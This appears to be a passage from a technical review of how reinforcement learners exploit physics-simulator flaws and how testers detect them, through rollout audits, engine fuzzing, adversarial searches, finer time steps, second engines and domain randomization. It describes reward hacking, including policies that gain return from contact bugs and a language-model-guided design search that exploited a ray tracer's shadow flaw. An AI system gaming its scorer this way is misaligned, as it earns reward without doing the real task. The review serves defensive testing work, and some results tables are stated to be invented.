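The depth of the overlap helps separate real artifacts from false alarms. On RoboDojo, 8 of 62 checked flags were real when the overlap was shallower than 3 mm, compared with 24 of 38 when it was deeper. Flags were most reliable when the overlap had grown by over 2 mm more than the two bodies had moved, with 15 of 18 real. A real overlap can't grow by more than the bodies move, so any tester with two consecutive steps and a contact report can use this simple check for false contacts.

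Overlap depth alone is a poor way to flag runs. On RoboLab, a rule that flagged the deepest overlaps had a precision of 13%, using the same measure of depth that Tang and colleagues penalized in training. A rule based only on top speed reached 20%. When Zhou and colleagues tuned the speed rule on the reviewed runs, it balanced false alarms and misses slightly better than SimuGuard did with its fixed thresholds. The comparison favors the speed rule because it was tuned and graded on the same runs, but it suggests that a simple rule can be enough once a tester has reviewed some runs.

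Recording also takes time. In SAPIEN, it adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms of computing and about 100 bytes of data to each 4 ms physics step. It lengthened LIBERO runs by 23% and accounted for 3 to 7% of running time in the Isaac Sim benchmarks.

### Auditing training rollouts

Zhou and colleagues did not apply SimuGuard to a learner's training rollouts, so the procedure below is an inference from how the tool works. It would test whether a learner's best results depend on artifacts, and whether the learner produces more artifacts as training goes on.

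The tester would save the seed and motor commands of every rollout, and anything else needed to replay it exactly. The detector would not need to run during training. RoboTwin's failed runs averaged about 25,000 steps, so full recording would add three to five minutes to a rollout of that length, or roughly 11 to 17 days of computing for 5,000 of them. Replaying only the 200 rollouts with the highest returns, with the detector on, would add 10 to 16 hours plus the time for the replays themselves.

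The runs with the highest returns are the natural place to start, because an exploit has to raise the return. But many robot learners receive only a pass or a fail. In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026), the learner trains on RoboTwin with a final reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so every success ties for the highest return. The tester could then sample successes at random from each stage of training.

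Failed rollouts are also worth sampling, because a contact error can distort training without producing an exploit. The standard method that Zhao and colleagues set out to improve gives every action in a failed rollout the same penalty, provided that other attempts at the task succeeded. If the physics engine ejects a correctly placed can and the rollout fails, this method penalizes the learner for placing it correctly.

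For each selected rollout with an artifact, the tester would rerun the recorded commands with the short cap and check whether the return fell. Rollouts with similar returns but no artifact would serve as controls. In LingBot-VA's original runs, 9% of successes on the container tasks contained an artifact. If that share rose steadily during training and most of those successes failed with the cap, the learner would probably be exploiting the flaw. The tester could then confirm this by running the trained policy in a repaired engine, where, unlike in a replay, the policy can respond to what happens.

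*RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on six RoboTwin tasks, none of which is among the five container tasks. LingBot-VA's 240 audited runs on the same six tasks contained no artifacts. A learner explores more widely than a finished model, so it might still produce some, but the can and bowl tasks would be a better first target.

Exact replay also needs checking at the scale of training. Zhou and colleagues replayed 110 RoboLab runs, originally run on a GPU in batches of 20, and all of them matched. Zang and colleagues used larger batches, running 64 to 256 RoboTwin scenes at once. A tester should first replay a few ordinary rollouts from a batch that large. If those don't match, a changed return in a capped rerun could come from the replay rather than the cap.

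## Searching for inputs that break the simulator

An audit of training rollouts finds a flaw only after a learner has run into it. A tester can instead deliberately search for flaws beforehand, whereas Feldt's evolutionary search found an overflow by accident. The search needs inputs, such as starting poses and motor commands, and an oracle, which is the software-testing term for the rule that decides whether an output is wrong.

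The simplest way to search, which needs no optimizer, is to run a few scripted policies before any training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises including a random policy, one that does nothing and some known to be bad. If any of them gets an impossible result, the environment is wrong. For example, a legged robot that does nothing should not travel across the floor.

### Fuzzing a physics engine

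Fuzzing is automated testing that generates many inputs and looks for ones that cause errors. In robotics, it usually targets the robot's own software. The fuzzers that *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026) surveys look for crashes in that software or for situations where a simulated robot collides with something.

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, turned fuzzing on the physics engines themselves. They chose engines that compute gradients as well as motion. A gradient gives the effect of a small change in the starting state on the final state, and some learning methods use it to improve a controller directly. The test has five steps:

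1. PHYFU starts from a valid state, applies random forces and saves the states that the engine passes through. These are the seeds. Random poses would be a poor substitute, since over 70% of the robot-arm poses that the team generated at random were impossible, for example with the hand inside a hard surface.
2. It takes a seed, changes the positions and velocities slightly, and runs both versions forward under the same forces.
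3. It uses the engine's gradients to adjust the change, over and over, until the two runs end in nearly the same state or it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.
4. It applies two oracles. If the runs still end in different states, the gradients failed to lead back to the seed, so PHYFU reports a gradient error. If the runs end in the same state but began in clearly different ones, it reports an error in the simulated motion.
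5. It reorders the waiting seeds, putting first those that are least like the seeds that have already passed.

The reordering relies on failures clustering. It increased the number of errors found by between 13% and 195%, depending on the scene, and added less than three hours to 192 hours of testing. Contact failures seem to cluster too. Zhou and colleagues took their 300 test poses for the can in the basket from around one known ejection, and PhysX ejected the can in most of them.

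Xiao and colleagues tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble, and Taichi. Each engine simulated balls bouncing between walls and one scene of its own, such as a robot arm or a jumping soft body. They ran 10,000 inputs in each of the eight settings. Of the 80,000 inputs, 5,932 triggered an error and about twenty others crashed the engine.

The total overstates the number of flaws a learner could exploit. In 341 cases the errors fitted no clear pattern, and Xiao and colleagues treat them as possible false alarms. Many others were gradient errors. In Brax's ball scene, 1,183 inputs failed, but at most 284 showed a wrong position or velocity. A wrong gradient can mislead a learner that uses gradients, but it adds no energy to the simulated world and doesn't affect a learner that works by trial and error, which does not use gradients from the simulator.

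Many inputs can also trigger the same bug. With the developers' help, the team traced seven bugs, and the developers had fixed two of them by the time the paper came out. The paper describes one bug from each engine:

| Engine | Bug | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble | Applies impulses twice when several objects collide at once | Motion |
| Brax | Models contact only at the end of each step | Motion |
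| Taichi | Compiles one programming instruction wrongly when computing gradients | Gradients |
| Warp | Reuses stored GPU code in a way that can set gradients to zero | Gradients |

A learner could exploit the Nimble bug. If contacts should rebound at their closing speed, doubling the impulses makes them separate at three times that speed, which multiplies the energy of the colliding motion by nine. If the doubled impulses were still equal and opposite, the total momentum would stay the same, although Xiao and colleagues say that the bug doubles it. A policy could gain the extra energy by making several parts collide at once.

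A Brax user had separately reported the contact problem after getting poor training results. Brax's developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators".

### How much contact behaviour PHYFU covers

PHYFU's motion oracle relies on the mathematical result that, under the same forces, different starting states can't lead to the same final state. This holds only if the motion is deterministic, non-chaotic and frictionless, and if the final state depends continuously on the starting state. These conditions exclude most of what a walking or gripping robot does. Because the result doesn't cover friction, PHYFU can't test for excess grip, creep or skidding in the wrong direction.

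Ordinary contact also breaks the rule. If a ball keeps half its speed at each bounce, it comes to rest on the same spot within about 0.6 seconds whether it is dropped from 10 cm or 20 cm. Because both starts lead to the same end state, the oracle would report an error even in a perfect simulator. The same happens whenever a foot lands and stays put, or a gripper closes on an object and holds it.

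Chaos is a problem even in the ball scene, because correct gradients can fail to lead back to the seed after enough collisions. Short runs reduce this risk. Xiao and colleagues also had to choose several thresholds for each scene by inspecting the results of 1,000 trial inputs at a time, and they warn that poorly chosen thresholds cause false alarms.

More seriously, some errors that create energy satisfy both oracles. Under explicit Euler, the energy of the fast tremble on a spring grew fiftyfold in a second. PHYFU would pass this integrator, because two trembles that start differently also end differently, with a gap that grows over time, and the gradients lead correctly from one to the other. It would be more likely to flag implicit Euler, which drains energy and so brings different runs closer together. PHYFU can still catch an energy error that occurs only in certain collisions, because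 the sudden change in motion can produce wrong gradients or make two different starts end alike.

PHYFU's method would not transfer easily to the false contact in PhysX that ejected the cans, because PhysX is a conventional engine built to compute motion rather than gradients, and the can was resting in a basket with friction. A tester could keep PHYFU's seeds and scheduling for such an engine but would need a different oracle.

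### Judging failures from video

Another possible oracle is a model that watches the simulation and judges whether it looks physically right. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, tested this on PhysiXFails, a collection of 1,000 video clips, mostly from games. Half of the clips showed a physics failure. Of these, 40% showed gravity failures, such as a police car hovering above a street, and 13% showed objects passing through each other.

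DEVIL, the best method at telling faulty clips from normal ones, was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate how natural the motion looks on a five-point scale. Methods built to spot unusual events in general video scored between 50% and 63.5%. One of them caught 97% of the failures but also flagged about 83% of the normal clips.

These scores are too low for a search in which failures are rare. DEVIL missed 38% of the failures and flagged about 24% of the normal clips. If one rollout in 1,000 contained a failure, only about one flag in 380 would be correct.

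Three other prompts for Gemini did much better, with accuracies of 80.6% to 89.5%, at naming the law that a clip broke, which should be the harder task. The best of them raised no false alarms. Li and colleagues don't explain why scores were higher on this task. They describe the results as covering the whole collection, but according to the caption of the results table, the results come from a subset of 39 clips with several failures each. Newer models would probably do better on both tasks.

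Even a better model couldn't detect every error from video. The can's jump in speed wasn't visible in the benchmark's camera footage, and a robot with too much grip can simply appear to walk well. In the same study, 28 of 32 software practitioners said that subtle physics errors are hard to notice by eye. A simulator can report every position, velocity and contact, so testers have little reason to rely on video alone. Video is more useful for reviewing rollouts that a numerical check has already flagged.

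### Learners that explore games for bugs

Game studios have gone further than robotics researchers in using learners as testers. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at the games company EA rewarded learning agents for moving towards a goal on a map where one wall had no collision shape. A scripted agent followed its planned route and never discovered the missing collision shape, but the learners found it and walked through the wall. They took about 88 million frames to reach 80% of the highest reward, less than an hour at the team's reported speed. On a similar map, they also found all five places where a player would get stuck.

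Early in training, these agents spread out over the whole map, but by the end they kept to the shortest path. A tester who examines only the finished policy would therefore miss most of the places the agents visited during training.

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, removed the goal and rewarded exploration. A place counted as new if it was more than 5 m from every place already visited. The reward for reaching place i was

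R = 0.5 × (1 − Nᵢ/500)

where Nᵢ is the number of visits so far, so a place paid nothing after 500 visits. With 320 agents, the search covered about 90% of a map 500 m square in 24 hours. Random actions reached only the easy areas.

The search found both a missing collision shape that the team had planted and a real contact fault. Agents kept getting stuck in a gap between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky. The oracle simply recorded any path that left the permitted area. The team closed the gap, which fixed the map but left the engine's response to a trapped body unchanged. Using several curious agents at once can also help. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that a group covered more of a 3D game than one agent, in less time.

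Reinforcement learners tend to find the same exploit repeatedly. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. Twenty ordinary training runs with different random seeds found only two ways of scoring. The team then trained agents one after another and gave no reward for repeating an earlier agent's type of shot within 2 m of that agent's usual position. Ten agents trained this way found ten different strategies in 14 hours on one computer. When the team first tried the method, six of the strategies matched exploits human testers had already reported.

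These exploits relied on weaknesses in the goalkeeper rather than the physics, but the method should carry over to physics testing. One weakness would carry over too, because someone has to decide beforehand what makes two exploits different. Fuchs and colleagues defined each strategy by its shot, so their program had no way to record it when an agent learned to score without shooting.

Language models can test games without any training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried this on two commercial online games in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*. Their system completed 95% of its tasks and found 15 bugs, 4 of them new, compared with 9 bugs for the best earlier automated method. Recognizing a bug remains difficult because nobody has told the tester what to look for, as Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) explain in *GBQA*. The best model in their test, Claude Opus 4.6, found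 48% of 124 known bugs in 30 small games. In a physics engine, a tester can recognize some bugs by checking for violations of conservation laws.

### Turning a learner against the simulator

These methods suggest a more direct search, in which a learner controls the robot as usual but is rewarded for breaking the physics. The reward at each physics step could be the unexplained energy from the power balance, how deeply solid bodies overlap, or how much an object's speed exceeds what gravity and the robot can account for. Zhou and colleagues' detector already measures something close to this excess speed.

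Energy and overlap depth need separate searches, because adding joules to millimetres would require arbitrary weights and because each measure suits different flaws. An energy reward works well for gains that build up smoothly, such as those from shaking. When an overlap causes a launch, the energy reward comes only at the launch, but the overlap usually deepens first, so rewarding depth can lead the learner there. A false contact appears without warning, so rewarding variety, such as new combinations of touching parts and angles, would probably work better than rewarding energy or depth.

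The robot has to keep its real limits during the search, because a robot with unlimited torque can break any simulator. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020) tests automated driving by having a learner control another car and try to cause a crash. The paper restricts that car to plausible driving, because an unrestricted one may ram its target from behind, which reveals little about the system under test. Fuchs and colleagues let their hockey agents act only every fifth frame and smoothed their stick movements, so that a human player could repeat whatever the agents found.

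The search could run as follows:

1. Copy the task's robot, objects, motor limits, action rate, physics step and solver settings.
2. Run scripted policies and ordinary movements, and record how large the chosen measure normally gets. Set the threshold above that.
3. Train a learner whose reward at each step is max(0, m − m₀), where m is the measure and m₀ the threshold.
4. Replay the highest-scoring rollouts from all stages of training. Keep a failure only if it recurs and a second measure or a person confirms it.
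5. Describe each failure by the parts involved, the type of contact and the law broken. Stop rewarding failures like it, and train a new learner from scratch.
6. When several learners in a row find nothing new, repair the simulator, rerun the saved failures and search again.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but no published study appears to have combined them for a robot simulator.

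| Part of the search | Where researchers have tried it |
|---|---|
| Checking an engine against physical laws on generated inputs | Four engines, without friction |
| Rewarding exploration | Game maps |
| Refusing reward for exploits already found | A hockey game |
| Repairing the simulator and searching again | An optics simulator |
| Rewarding a learner for simulator error | Learned simulators, with MuJoCo as the correct answer |
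| Rewarding unexplained energy or overlap | Proposal only |

Dann and colleagues' error-seeking learner comes closest to the proposal, but it needed an accurate simulator for comparison. A conservation law would replace that simulator.

The optics case shows why one round is not enough. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model wrote and rewrote solar panel designs, and a program scored them by tracing rays of sunlight. The best early designs had panels floating in mid-air. After the team ruled those out, the search turned to slivers less than a millimetre wide and to closely stacked panels, whose shadows the ray tracer failed to register. The ray tracer had this flaw from the start, but an easier exploit had hidden it. The team wrote its patches with a coding agent, and a human expert helped decide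 which designs broke the laws of physics. The team was looking for good solar panels and found these flaws only because exploiting them raised the score.

### What a search can miss

An adversarial learner will exploit mistakes in the oracle as readily as mistakes in the engine. For example, the power balance might use the torque that the policy commanded, even though the simulator limits the torque it applies. If the policy commands a huge torque against a joint's motion, the balance records a large energy loss that never occurred, and the robot's real energy then looks unexplained. A reward for overlap has a similar problem in a soft-contact engine, where the robot can sink further into the floor by pressing harder, so the threshold has to rise with the contact force. Confirming each failure with a second measure catches many of these mistakes. The search cannot reveal a flaw that none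 of the measures respond to, such as too much grip under a foot that stays still.

A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the simulator has none, because a long training run can reach rare errors that a shorter test misses. If 10,000 random rollouts contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but only for rollouts chosen the same way, and a task learner chooses its rollouts differently. The calculation doesn't work for an adversarial learner's rollouts, because they aren't independent. Fuchs and colleagues found that two searches with different random seeds each discovered strategies that the other missed. They therefore warn that a repair hasn't been proven to work just because the exploit doesn't reappear. To check the repair, someone has to try the old exploit again.

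Many of the flaws that a search does find won't matter to the task. A robot rewarded for placing a can in a basket gains nothing from a posture that fires the can across the room. To find the flaws that matter, a tester could add the task reward back in:

reward = task reward + k × max(0, m − m₀)

With a large k, the search finds the worst errors. As k falls, the learner keeps only the errors that reduce task reward slightly or increase it. If a violation remains when k reaches zero, the task itself rewards it, and the tester can check for an exploit by removing the error and measuring the return again. This procedure is also a proposal.

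The opposite problem is harder to solve, because the task reward may lead a learner to states that the tester's search never visits. The cartwheeling half-cheetah built up its speed over a long chain of movements, whereas a search that rewarded overlap might have kept pressing a foot into the floor and never left the starting area. A tester can reduce this risk by saving states from the task learner at intervals during training and starting new searches from them, much as the curious game agents restarted from places they had seldom visited, but the search then has to continue for as long as the training does.

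## Changing the simulator: finer steps, second engines and domain randomization

A tester who searches for flaws before training has to guess which states the learner will reach. After training, the tester can keep the policy fixed and change the simulator. If the policy's return depends on a numerical flaw, the return should change when the flaw shrinks or disappears. Engineers can also change the simulator during training, hoping to make an exploit unrewarding before the policy learns it.

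### Rerunning a policy at a finer step

The easiest test is to rerun the trained policy at half and at a quarter of the original physics step, which training code usually makes simple. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the robots train in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab and receive a new action every 20 ms. Three of them use 5 ms physics steps, four per action, and a fourth uses 2 ms steps, ten per action. A tester can shorten the physics step and raise the number of steps per action in proportion, so that the policy still acts every 20 ms.

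Running a hundred 20-second rollouts at each of the three step sizes takes 2.8 million steps in total, or 0.28% of a billion-step training run. The table gives invented results, in metres, for two policies that walk and a third that throws an object.

| Policy | 5 ms | 2.5 ms | 1.25 ms | 5 ms, four times the solver passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Stamping robot | 12.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 11.7 |
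| Thrower | 1.6 | 6.5 | 26 | 1.6 |

The walker's return barely changes. If returns from single rollouts have a standard deviation of 2 m, the difference between two 100-rollout averages has a standard error of 0.28 m, so a drop of 0.3 m could easily be chance.

The stamping robot loses 5 m at the first halving and 2.5 m at the second. When an error shrinks in proportion to the step, the return at an infinitely short step is roughly

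R(0) ≈ 2R(h/2) − R(h)

Both pairs of neighbouring columns give 2 m for the stamping robot, which suggests that the error shrinks in this way. The walker, at about 9.6 m, is really the better policy. Extra solver passes hardly affect the stamping, so its gain comes from the step size, not from an unfinished contact calculation.

The thrower's return rises as the time step shrinks. The policy relies on a false overlap of 20 mm, which the solver clears in one step. At a 5 ms step, the object leaves at 4 m/s and, thrown at 45°, lands 1.6 m away. Each halving of the step doubles the speed and quadruples the distance. Results from a correct simulation should converge as the step shrinks, so a return that keeps rising is also evidence of a flaw. A tester who looks only for falling returns would miss this policy.

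### False alarms

Contact is chaotic enough that a simulation can fail at one step size by chance. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) simulated a robot stacking cylinders at many step sizes and counted a run as invalid if a cylinder ended up more than 1 cm from its target. The Webots simulator gave valid results up to 48 ms. Another simulator had an isolated failure at 4 ms, when the tower collapsed shortly before the end of the run. Testing only that step size would have given a misleading picture of the simulator, so it is safer to test several step sizes with many rollouts.

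A policy can also depend on the old time step without gaining an advantage from it. Suppose the engine uses implicit Euler, which drains energy from springs. A joint that oscillates at 20 rad/s loses 86% of its energy in a second at a 5 ms step, but only 39% at 1.25 ms. A robot that learned to balance with the heavier damping may wobble and fall without it. Its return depends on a numerical error, but correct physics might have allowed an equally good policy. The tester can check this by training a new policy at the finer step. If its return there matches the old policy's return at 5 ms, the error gave the old policy no advantage. The stamping robot did gain from the error, so a policy retrained at the finer step would reach about 10 m instead of 12.

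Some settings are defined per physics step, so their effect changes with the step size. A sensor delay stored as two steps lasts 10 ms with a 5 ms step, but only 5 ms if the step is halved. An engine that removes a fifth of an overlap per step leaves 41% of it after 20 ms with a 5 ms step, but only 3% with a step a quarter as long, so the floor becomes much harder. The tester has to convert these settings into seconds before changing the step.

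The finer-step test can also miss flaws. A bad rebound rule or a square friction limit is just as wrong with a 1 ms step as with a 5 ms step. Kurtz and Castro (2025) point out in *CENIC* that with soft contact, the small gap that opens under a sliding object grows with the contact's damping and doesn't vanish as the step gets shorter, though MuJoCo's developers play down the gap. A policy that gains from skimming over the floor could therefore pass the test at every step size.

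### Letting the error set the step

CENIC, which Kurtz and Castro built in the Drake simulator, spares the user from choosing a step at all. The user sets a tolerance, ε, and the integrator finds a step that meets it:

1. From the present state, it takes one full step of length h.
2. From the same state, it takes two steps of length h/2.
3. It compares the two sets of final positions and records the largest difference, e.
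4. If e is within the tolerance, it keeps the result of the two half-steps. Otherwise it goes back and tries a shorter step.

The next step length is about

h′ = 0.9 · h · √(ε/e)

so an error of four times the tolerance cuts the step to 45% of its length, and a very small error lets it grow.

Engineering software has worked this way for decades, but the older methods have to take tiny steps when contact is stiff. Kurtz and Castro made two main changes. They wrote the contact calculation as a convex problem, which has a single lowest point that the solver can always find, however long the step. They also left velocities out of the error estimate. When a ball hits a table slightly earlier in one calculation than in the other, the velocities differ sharply for a moment while the positions stay close. Ignoring that brief difference made contact-heavy scenes run more than ten times as fast.

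Their hardest test replayed a real robot's movements. The robot dropped a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tipped the bin out over a wire dish rack. With coarse settings, objects passed through the wires or rattled.

| Setting | Speed relative to real time | Visible artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.1 | 218% | Yes |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| Tolerance 0.001 | 342% | No |
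| Tolerance 0.0001 | 132% | No |
| Fixed step, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed step, 1 ms | 21% | No |

Adjusting the step size gave a result without visible artifacts 16 times as fast as the fixed step did, because the integrator took short steps only during the difficult collisions. However, Kurtz and Castro judged artifacts by eye, and a learner can exploit errors that nobody sees.

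The tolerance works roughly as a length in metres, so 0.001 means about 1 mm. Kurtz and Castro advise setting it slightly below the size of the smallest feature in the scene, but they do not guarantee that thin objects never overlap. The tolerance applies to each step separately. In another of their tests, simulating ten seconds of 20 hard objects falling into a box took 510 steps. An error of the full 1 mm in the same direction at every step would have added up to half a metre. Random errors would mostly cancel, but a learner gains by finding movements whose errors add up.

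Even so, CENIC's variable step is safer than the one Cheney's soft robots exploited, because it shortens whenever the contact calculation goes badly, whatever the robot's shape.

CENIC isn't yet a replacement for the engines that learners train in. All the published results use a single processor thread, whereas training often runs thousands of scenes at once on a GPU, and Kurtz and Castro leave policy learning to future work. But CENIC is already useful for testing. If a robot runs in Drake, a tester can run the policy once with fixed steps and once with error control, using the same contact model both times. A change in the return would then suggest that the step size is the cause.

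### Moving the policy to a second engine

A finer time step does not change the engine's rules or fix its bugs. Another engine may not share them, so a policy that depends on one engine's flaw should do badly in another. But policies with no known exploit often do badly in other engines too.

In *PolySim*, Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to copy 14 recorded movements, then tested each policy in four simulators. An attempt failed if, at any moment, the parts of the robot's body were on average more than half a metre from where they should have been.

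| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |

Every policy was nearly perfect in the simulator it was trained in and much worse in almost every other one. Policies transferred poorly even between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, which both run on PhysX. These policies were probably not all exploiting flaws. When a robot can only just perform a movement, small differences in motors, friction or contact can make it fail, and the policies had trained without any randomized parameters.

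Engines can differ a good deal in how far a foot sinks into the ground. Kurtz and Castro dropped a model of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robot in two simulators with 1 ms steps and default settings. It sank up to 31 mm in MuJoCo, compared with 6.4 mm in CENIC's fixed-step mode. Much of that gap comes from how soft each simulator makes the ground, which is a modelling choice.

Policies can also transfer well between simulators. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid, to walk in Isaac Gym and tested it in MuJoCo. At a commanded forward speed of 0.8 m/s, the typical speed error was between 0.13 and 0.20 m/s, depending on the training method. All the policies had trained with some form of random disturbance, and walking tolerates more error than copying an athlete's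 jump.

Running both engines at finer steps makes a drop in performance easier to interpret. Suppose the stamping robot covers 12, 7 and 4.5 m in one engine as the step shrinks, and 3, 2.5 and 2.25 m in another. Both series are approaching 2 m, so the engines are solving the same equations with different accuracy, and numerical error produced most of the distance in the first engine. If the robot instead covers 12 m in one engine and 3 m in the other at every step size, the tester can't tell whether the cause is a modelling difference or a flaw that doesn't depend on the step, and has to compare the recorded contacts.

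Good results in a second engine are weaker evidence if the two engines share methods or code. PhysX and DART both use the square friction limit, so a robot that gains grip in one by pushing towards a corner of the square might also do so in the other. According to Kurtz and Castro, MuJoCo, Drake, Chrono and Siconos all use the kind of convex contact method that lets sliding objects hover. The best second engine is one that handles the suspected flaw differently. Kaup and colleagues note that users of Gazebo, a robot simulator, can easily switch between ODE, Bullet, Simbody and DART.

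### Training in several engines at once

Lei and colleagues mainly proposed training one policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis at the same time. This policy succeeded in 56.4% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. That was 6.4 percentage points better than the policy trained only in Isaac Gym, and 52.8 points better than the one trained only in Isaac Sim, the weakest of the three single-engine policies. The paper's abstract gives the 52.8-point figure. Each round of training took 5.0 seconds, only slightly longer than the 4.7 seconds for Genesis, the slowest engine, alone. Training in one engine after another worked less well because the policy tended to lose what it had learned in the earlier ones.

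A smaller comparison suggests that the choice of engines matters, though it tested only one movement, so the result could be luck. Policies trained in a single PhysX-based simulator with randomized parameters succeeded in 10% of MuJoCo attempts. Training in both PhysX-based simulators also gave 10%, and adding Genesis raised the success rate to 100%.

Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of engines has a smaller gap to reality than any single engine. The proof uses the best possible blend and assumes that this blend is closer to reality than each engine alone, which is reasonable when the engines err in different directions. But if three engines give a stamping robot 1, 2 and 3 cm of free travel per stamp, no blend is better than the first engine, and an equal blend gives 2 cm.

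### Noise as an early form of randomization

Varying the parameters of one engine is much more common than training in several. The idea dates back to at least 1995, when Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (*Noise and The Reality Gap*) evolved controllers for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. Their simulator updated only every 100 ms, and they hoped random noise in the sensors and motors would mask this coarseness and other flaws. They tried no noise, noise at the level they had measured on the real robot, and twice that level, with five evolutionary runs for each level and task. Then they moved the controllers to the real robot and scored by eye, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

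| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Without noise in the simulator, one controller learned to circle the room by always turning exactly 90°. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted off course and hit obstacles on its blind side. Realistic noise makes this strategy fail in simulation too.

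Adding noise had removed one unrealistic strategy, but too much noise allowed another to succeed. One light-seeking controller drove forward only when both of its light sensors read above a threshold, and when it faced the lamp both readings fell just short. In the simulator with double noise, random jumps pushed both readings over the threshold often enough for the robot to reach the light. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

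Jakobi and colleagues called their support for the blurring idea inconclusive. They ran each setting only five times and scored the results by eye, which is weak evidence. Both strategies also depended on unrealistic noise, which is a modelling gap. Nobody tested whether noise had hidden the errors caused by the 100 ms step.

Domain randomization now usually means drawing new physical values for each training rollout or each copy of the robot. The standard version that Cha and colleagues used for comparison varied the mass of each body part and the ground friction by up to 40% either way. It also varied joint damping and the delay before a command took effect, and gave the robot random pushes. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, showed how much the choice of ranges matters. They trained simulated hoppers and walkers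 in DART, tested them in MuJoCo, and used the MuJoCo scores to adjust the ranges of the masses, damping and gravity. The adjusted ranges raised returns by an average of 102% for the hopper and 80% for the walker. But a tester who tunes the ranges this way can no longer use MuJoCo as an independent check, because the tuning may have fitted the ranges to MuJoCo's own errors.

### What averaging cannot remove

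Let ξ be one draw of the physical values and θ a policy. The return in the simulator is the return under an exact solution of the same equations plus an error:

simulated return(θ, ξ) = exact return(θ, ξ) + error(θ, ξ)

Randomized training maximizes the average of the left side over all draws. If the error is the same whatever the draw, the average is

average simulated return(θ) = average exact return(θ) + error(θ)

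and the error comes through untouched. A stamping robot with an exact return of 2 m and an error of 10 m still beats a walker with an exact return of 10 m, whether the learner trains on one simulator or a million. More draws reduce the simulation optimization bias that Muratore and colleagues defined, but not an error that every draw contains. The fault that threw cans out of baskets in PhysX was nearly this stubborn, since neither a tenfold heavier can nor extra solver passes made ejections much rarer.

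Randomization works better against an exploit that needs precise values. Suppose a trick adds 10 m when the friction coefficient is between 0.79 and 0.81, and costs 1 m otherwise. If training draws the coefficient evenly from 0.5 to 1.1, the trick works in one draw out of 30. On average it gains 0.33 m and costs 0.97 m, so the learner does better without it. More generally, an exploit that works in a fraction q of the draws, gains G there and costs L elsewhere still pays if

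qG > (1 − q)L

If the gain and loss stayed the same, the trick would raise average return if it worked in more than one draw in 11. An exploit that loses nothing when it fails raises average return however rarely it works. The same rule applies to training in several engines. With three engines used equally, an exploit that works in only one raises average return if its gain there is more than twice its loss in each of the others.

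### The theory in favour of randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that randomized training can find a good policy for the real world without any real data. In the core of their argument, one of M simulators matches reality, and a policy's loss in each simulator is how far its return falls short of the best possible there. If some policy loses at most C in every simulator, its average loss is at most C. Randomized training finds the policy with the best average return, so that policy's average loss is also at most C. Its total loss is therefore at most MC, and since no loss can be negative, its loss in the realistic simulator is at most MC too.

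It is harder to show that a policy with a small C exists. Chen and colleagues construct one that first identifies which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. The resulting limit on the loss grows only with powers of the logarithm of the rollout's length if the simulators are clearly distinct, and roughly with the square root of the length if some are nearly alike. In the second case, quadrupling the length roughly halves the limit on the loss per step.

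The proof needs several assumptions. The policy must have memory, since it can't identify a simulator from a single observation. Training must find the policy that performs best on average across the simulators, which real algorithms don't guarantee. The robot must be able to get from any state to any other in a limited average time. A humanoid whose rollout ends when it falls doesn't meet this condition. Without it, the loss can grow in proportion to the rollout's length, which is the fastest it can grow. When parameters vary continuously, training must also have a reasonable chance of drawing a simulator close to the real one.

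For numerical flaws, the theorem's most important assumption is that one of the simulators matches reality. If they all use the same faulty contact solver, none of them matches, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If one has a correct solver, the theorem can help, but a policy with memory could still learn to recognize the faulty simulators, stamp in those, and walk normally in the correct one. That policy would transfer well, but its training returns would be too high, and an audit of its training rollouts would find many exploits.

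### When TOCABI's joints became springy

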